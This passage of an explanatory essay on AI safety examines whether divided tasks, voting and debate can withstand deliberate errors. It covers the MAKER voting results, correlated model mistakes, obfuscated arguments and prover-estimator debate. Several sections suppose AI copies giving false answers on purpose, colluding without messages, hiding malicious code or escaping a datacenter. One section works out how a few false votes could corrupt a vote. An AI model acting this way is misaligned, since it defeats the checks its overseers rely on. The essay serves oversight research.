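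Ought later divided up the work of judging arguments. It wrote short arguments for claims about movie reviews and showed each participant one step, without the review or the other steps. The participants could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones, because some arguments for false claims contained a step that looked implausible on its own. The false claims were deliberate, but the participants judged them honestly. In a tree of imitated engineers, the copies that judge the arguments may also give false answers on purpose.

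These experiments don't settle whether large tasks divide well. A small group's failure to solve a hard problem is weak evidence about what a tree of a million calls could do. Ought's longer-term plans relied on larger trees, perhaps with machines doing some of the dividing.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used language models to test a much larger tree of steps. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In earlier tests, single models had solved the puzzle reliably only up to five or six disks.

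Each call to the model in MAKER makes one move. The model receives the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy:

- If the previous move was not of the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
- Otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

The model returns its move and the new position, and the next call starts from there. Several calls attempt every step, and MAKER accepts the first answer that is k votes ahead of every other. If a call is right with probability p, and all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer, the chance that the right answer wins is

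1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The model Meyerson and colleagues used, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, got about 0.22% of moves wrong in a preliminary test. With one vote per step, it would make about 2,300 mistakes over the whole puzzle. By the formula, requiring a lead of two votes would reduce this to about five, and a lead of three to about 0.01. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

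Small steps make this voting practical. At the same error rate, a call that had to make 1,000 moves in a row would get them all right only about 11% of the time, so most votes would be wrong.

Meyerson and colleagues projected what it would cost to have a 95% chance of solving the whole puzzle:

| Model | Wrong moves | Lead needed | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
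| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |

MAKER used gpt-4.1-mini instead of the cheapest option because its hosting service was more reliable. It discarded badly formatted responses and any longer than 750 tokens (short pieces of text). Long responses were often a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong, and those over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. With these rules and a required lead of three votes, MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

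The errors in individual votes were accidental and mostly unrelated. When gpt-4.1-mini attempted the same 10,000 random steps twice, it never got the same step wrong twice. The full run had a few difficult steps, though, and one took 18 votes. In both wrong responses that Meyerson and colleagues print for that step, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and proposed the same illegal move. MAKER counted the two responses as different answers only because they described the resulting position differently.

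On a step like this, more votes make the result worse if the wrong answer becomes the more common one. Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. By the formula, requiring a lead of three votes would select the wrong answer 77% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten would select it 98% of the time.

### Why the puzzle is a favorable case

The researchers supplied MAKER's strategy and the size of each step, so MAKER didn't have to find the steps itself. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), Cognizant's own account of the work, describes MAKER as carrying out a known plan and leaves generating ideas and planning for later research.

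The puzzle also has exactly one right move at every step under this strategy, and a few lines of ordinary code can check each move. Votes are easy to count because correct answers match exactly. The researchers knew the answers in advance, so they could measure the error rate on a sample and work out the voting lead they needed. For the dam, nobody could measure the error rate without first answering many of the questions.

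Each position in the puzzle also contains everything the next call needs. But an engineer judging a soil test may need to remember an odd detail in a drawing from another part of the file, and a short message may leave that detail out.

The steps in MAKER are small, but they aren't error-tolerant. Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle because it allows no errors, and they used voting at every step to prevent them. MAKER is therefore evidence that voting can make many small steps reliable when errors are accidental and mostly independent. It doesn't show whether a task can still turn out well after some steps go wrong.

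*Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025), published a month later, uses the same puzzle but accepts any legal sequence of moves that reaches the goal, so a wasted move does no lasting harm. This is slightly closer to an error-tolerant task, but the errors are again accidental, and every illegal move can still be detected from the puzzle's rules.

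Meyerson and colleagues tried a more general version of MAKER, in which some model calls propose ways to split a problem and others vote on the proposals. With enough votes, it solved every test problem that involved multiplying two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is a small step toward finding ways to split problems automatically, but schools already teach a good way to split multiplication.

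They also argue that tiny steps would make AI safer, because each call sees and influences very little and collusion between separate calls would be harder. They didn't test this, and if every copy shared a malign hypothesis, the copies wouldn't need to exchange messages to collude.

### How often models make the same mistake

If copies of one model share mistakes, a designer might hope to do better with several different models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how different their mistakes are. They took the answers of many models to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, and looked at how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

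| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On HuggingFace, every pair of models agreed more often than random guessing would predict. Models from the same company or with the same basic design tended to agree more. But two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the Helm questions that both got wrong.

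All these errors were accidental. Some of the agreement is unsurprising, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and people would probably fall for it too. The figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often two models fail on the same question. That matters for yes-or-no checks, where two wrong answers always agree, so a voting scheme needs models that fail on different questions.

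Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even after accounting for models that shared a company or design. They report that a 2025 study by Goel and others found the same pattern. If the pattern continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but voting among them will remove a smaller share of those mistakes.

Shared mistakes also weaken checking. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, and found that this inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader. A wrong answer counted as correct whenever the grader had made the same mistake.

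A 2024 study by Wu and others found that programs written by a single model varied less than the human-written programs it had learned from. Changing the prompt or making the model's choices more random didn't make them vary enough. MAKER's votes were still independent enough for the puzzle, where nearly every question was easy. A city would most want a vote on the hard questions about a dam, such as those about an unusual pattern of leakage, but copies are more likely to share a mistake on hard questions.

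### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Researchers have studied deliberate errors more in work on debate between AI systems. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported tests in which people played both the debaters and the judges, with one debater arguing for a wrong answer. They fixed several problems with the rules, but a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument. They had no solution to the problem and thought it might be an important limitation for amplification as well as debate.

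A standard example uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't find the factors, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides all the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains one. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but doesn't know which. Whichever range the honest debater picks, the dishonest one divides it into ten smaller ranges and makes the same claims again. The range they reach at the end almost certainly contains no factor, so the dishonest debater will appear to be right.

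The debaters can't always avoid this by writing out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may be able to check a short calculation that would become impossibly long if a human had to check every step. Debate therefore follows one path down the tree of claims, and a flaw can be elsewhere in the tree.

Something similar could happen with the dam. Suppose a captured answer divides the question about seepage into 36 stretches of foundation, each so short that its leakage looks normal. The 36 copies below answer as the real engineer would, and all report that nothing is wrong. Only one answer is captured, yet every later answer supports the false conclusion that the foundation is sound.

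The engineer might know from a wet patch below the site that water is getting through somewhere, but checking the 36 answers would reveal nothing wrong with any of them, because the flaw is in how the question was divided. The harm from a captured answer therefore depends on whether it can affect which questions other copies receive, as well as on its claims about the rock. A fixed list of questions written by the engineer would prevent a captured answer from changing them, but it requires a good division in advance, as MAKER did.

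### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules under which an obfuscated argument should lose. One AI system, Alice, is the prover, and another, Bob, is the estimator:

1. Alice gives an answer to the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice divides the question into a few subclaims that would settle it.
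3. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and how the subclaims depend on one another.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and divides it in turn.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the last subclaim.

Alice earns a reward if Bob's estimates in one round contradict his earlier estimate in the direction she predicted. In the last round, the human's judgment replaces Bob's new estimates.

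Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither of them can tell which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 10% chance of being it. Alice will probably choose a true subclaim, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does this again, the next error is only about one point, and she can't gain much from errors this small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average, Bob can prevent Alice from gaining this way without needing much more computing power than she has, provided each question has only a few subclaims.

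An honest Alice now has a harder task, because Bob can cast a little doubt on many true subclaims at once. Her argument has to survive that doubt, so the proof needs a condition called stability. Suppose each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, in any pattern. The argument is stable with constant c if the conclusion then changes with probability at most cε.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of concluding that most studies support a drug's effectiveness when two thirds of them do. Someone would have to overturn a quarter of the favorable studies to remove the majority. If they choose that quarter at random, each favorable study changes with probability 1/4 and the conclusion always changes, so c is 4.

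An argument in which ten subclaims must all be true is more delicate. Falsifying one at random changes any given subclaim with probability 1/10 but always overturns the conclusion, so c is 10. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows in proportion to cᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. With four rounds, cᵈ is 256 when c is 4 and 10,000 when c is 10. A tree with ten subclaims per claim also has 10,000 claims at the bottom after four rounds, so the method saves nothing when every step is essential.

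Splitting a question into many subclaims also raises the bound on Bob's computation, which contains a factor of 2³ʲ, where j is the number of subclaims per question. For ten subclaims this factor is about a billion, and for the 36 checks under each topic of the dam it is about 3 × 10³². The engineer would have to split each question into only two or three subclaims and use more rounds.

If Alice can find only an unstable argument for a true claim, the rules reject it. The city might then fail to get approval for a good dam, but the guarantee against a dishonest Alice doesn't depend on stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof-checking program for claims that depend on every step, such as mathematical proofs, and debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. The dam involves both kinds of claim. A strong record of soil tests can survive a few mistakes,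 but one leaking seam can make the foundation unsafe.

A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability. The corrected result is still purely theoretical. It covers deliberate errors, because Alice may follow any dishonest strategy within the allowed computing power. But it limits only her average reward over the training questions and doesn't guarantee a correct verdict on each one, so a system could still argue honestly until a question about one particular dam comes up.

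Stability is also different from tolerating a fixed number of captured answers. If malign hypotheses are certain to falsify particular subclaims, ε is 1 for those subclaims and the condition gives no protection. In the drug example, removing the majority takes 100 captured answers if there are 600 studies but only ten if there are 60, so 69 would be enough only in the second case. The constant is 4 in both cases, so a city would need to know the number of separate pieces of evidence as well as the constant.

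### A safety case that allows some errors

Buhl and colleagues build prover-estimator debate into their safety case, a structured argument that their AI research system is safe enough to use. The system's tasks would take a person 5 to 15 days, and its developers would have to defend four main claims:

1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A system that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
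3. Continued training keeps the share of mistakes small while the system is in use.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome with that many mistakes.

The fourth claim comes closer than any other work to addressing whether a limited number of captured answers can add up to a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues defend it with the test described earlier, which compares the number of bad actions that would cause an unacceptable outcome with the number the system is likely to take. They consider that the system could do serious damage by producing false research, hiding malicious code in what it sends out, or escaping from its datacenter, but they work out only the case of false research.

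Experts who look for possible attacks would estimate the first number, and the second would follow from the system's error rate in a single run. Buhl and colleagues don't give a value for either, so the claim is only an outline of an argument.

They also list ways it could fail. Further training might make the system more capable, so it needs fewer bad actions than the experts estimated. The system might also spread slightly misleading statements across many papers, with each statement too minor for the checks to catch.

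The comparison also covers only one run at a time. Suppose sabotage takes 50 bad actions and a run contains about ten. A single run is safe, but five runs together might not be. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that separate runs might coordinate without communicating, even if the developers reset the datacenter after each one, because they all use the same underlying system. This is a serious problem for imitated engineers, because every copy may contain the same malign hypotheses.

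The second claim depends on whether research questions divide well, and here the safety case has gaps. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know what evidence would establish stability. They also worry that some good judgments come from long experience and can't be broken down into a chain of arguments. A dishonest system might also use a word in different senses in different subclaims. In one part of the dam's file, "tight" rock could mean rock that leaks slowly, and in another part, rock that doesn't leak at all. Each subclaim would look correct to whoever judged it, and prover-estimator debate has no rule against changing a word's meaning between subclaims.

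*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes this kind of work more generally, arguing that alignment safety cases have moved away from established practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers there use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Too often, the paper says, researchers use one to justify a system after building it. For the dam, engineers following the established practice would start with the ways it can fail and work out which answers could lead to each. That would also help show how much harm a captured answer can do.

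### A fixed number of deliberate errors

Nobody appears to have tested a divided task against an attacker who can choose a fixed number of answers to falsify. The debate experiments had a dishonest participant but did not limit that person's false statements. MAKER's errors were easy to count but accidental.

Accidental errors are a poor substitute for captured answers. At an error rate of 0.22%, roughly 6,900 of MAKER's about three million votes would have been wrong, and voting corrected them all because they were scattered. An attacker could have gotten a wrong move accepted with only three false votes for it, cast before any honest votes, and could have corrupted 23 moves with 69 false votes.

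MAKER could withstand 69 false votes by requiring a lead of 70. At the projected prices, this would cost about $82,000 instead of $3,500. But it works only if something else limits the false votes to 69 and the honest copies nearly always agree on the right move, as they do in the puzzle. Honest engineers might disagree about whether a few boreholes show that a dam's foundation will hold. For questions like that, nobody has measured how many false answers a group can withstand, or what it would cost to withstand more.
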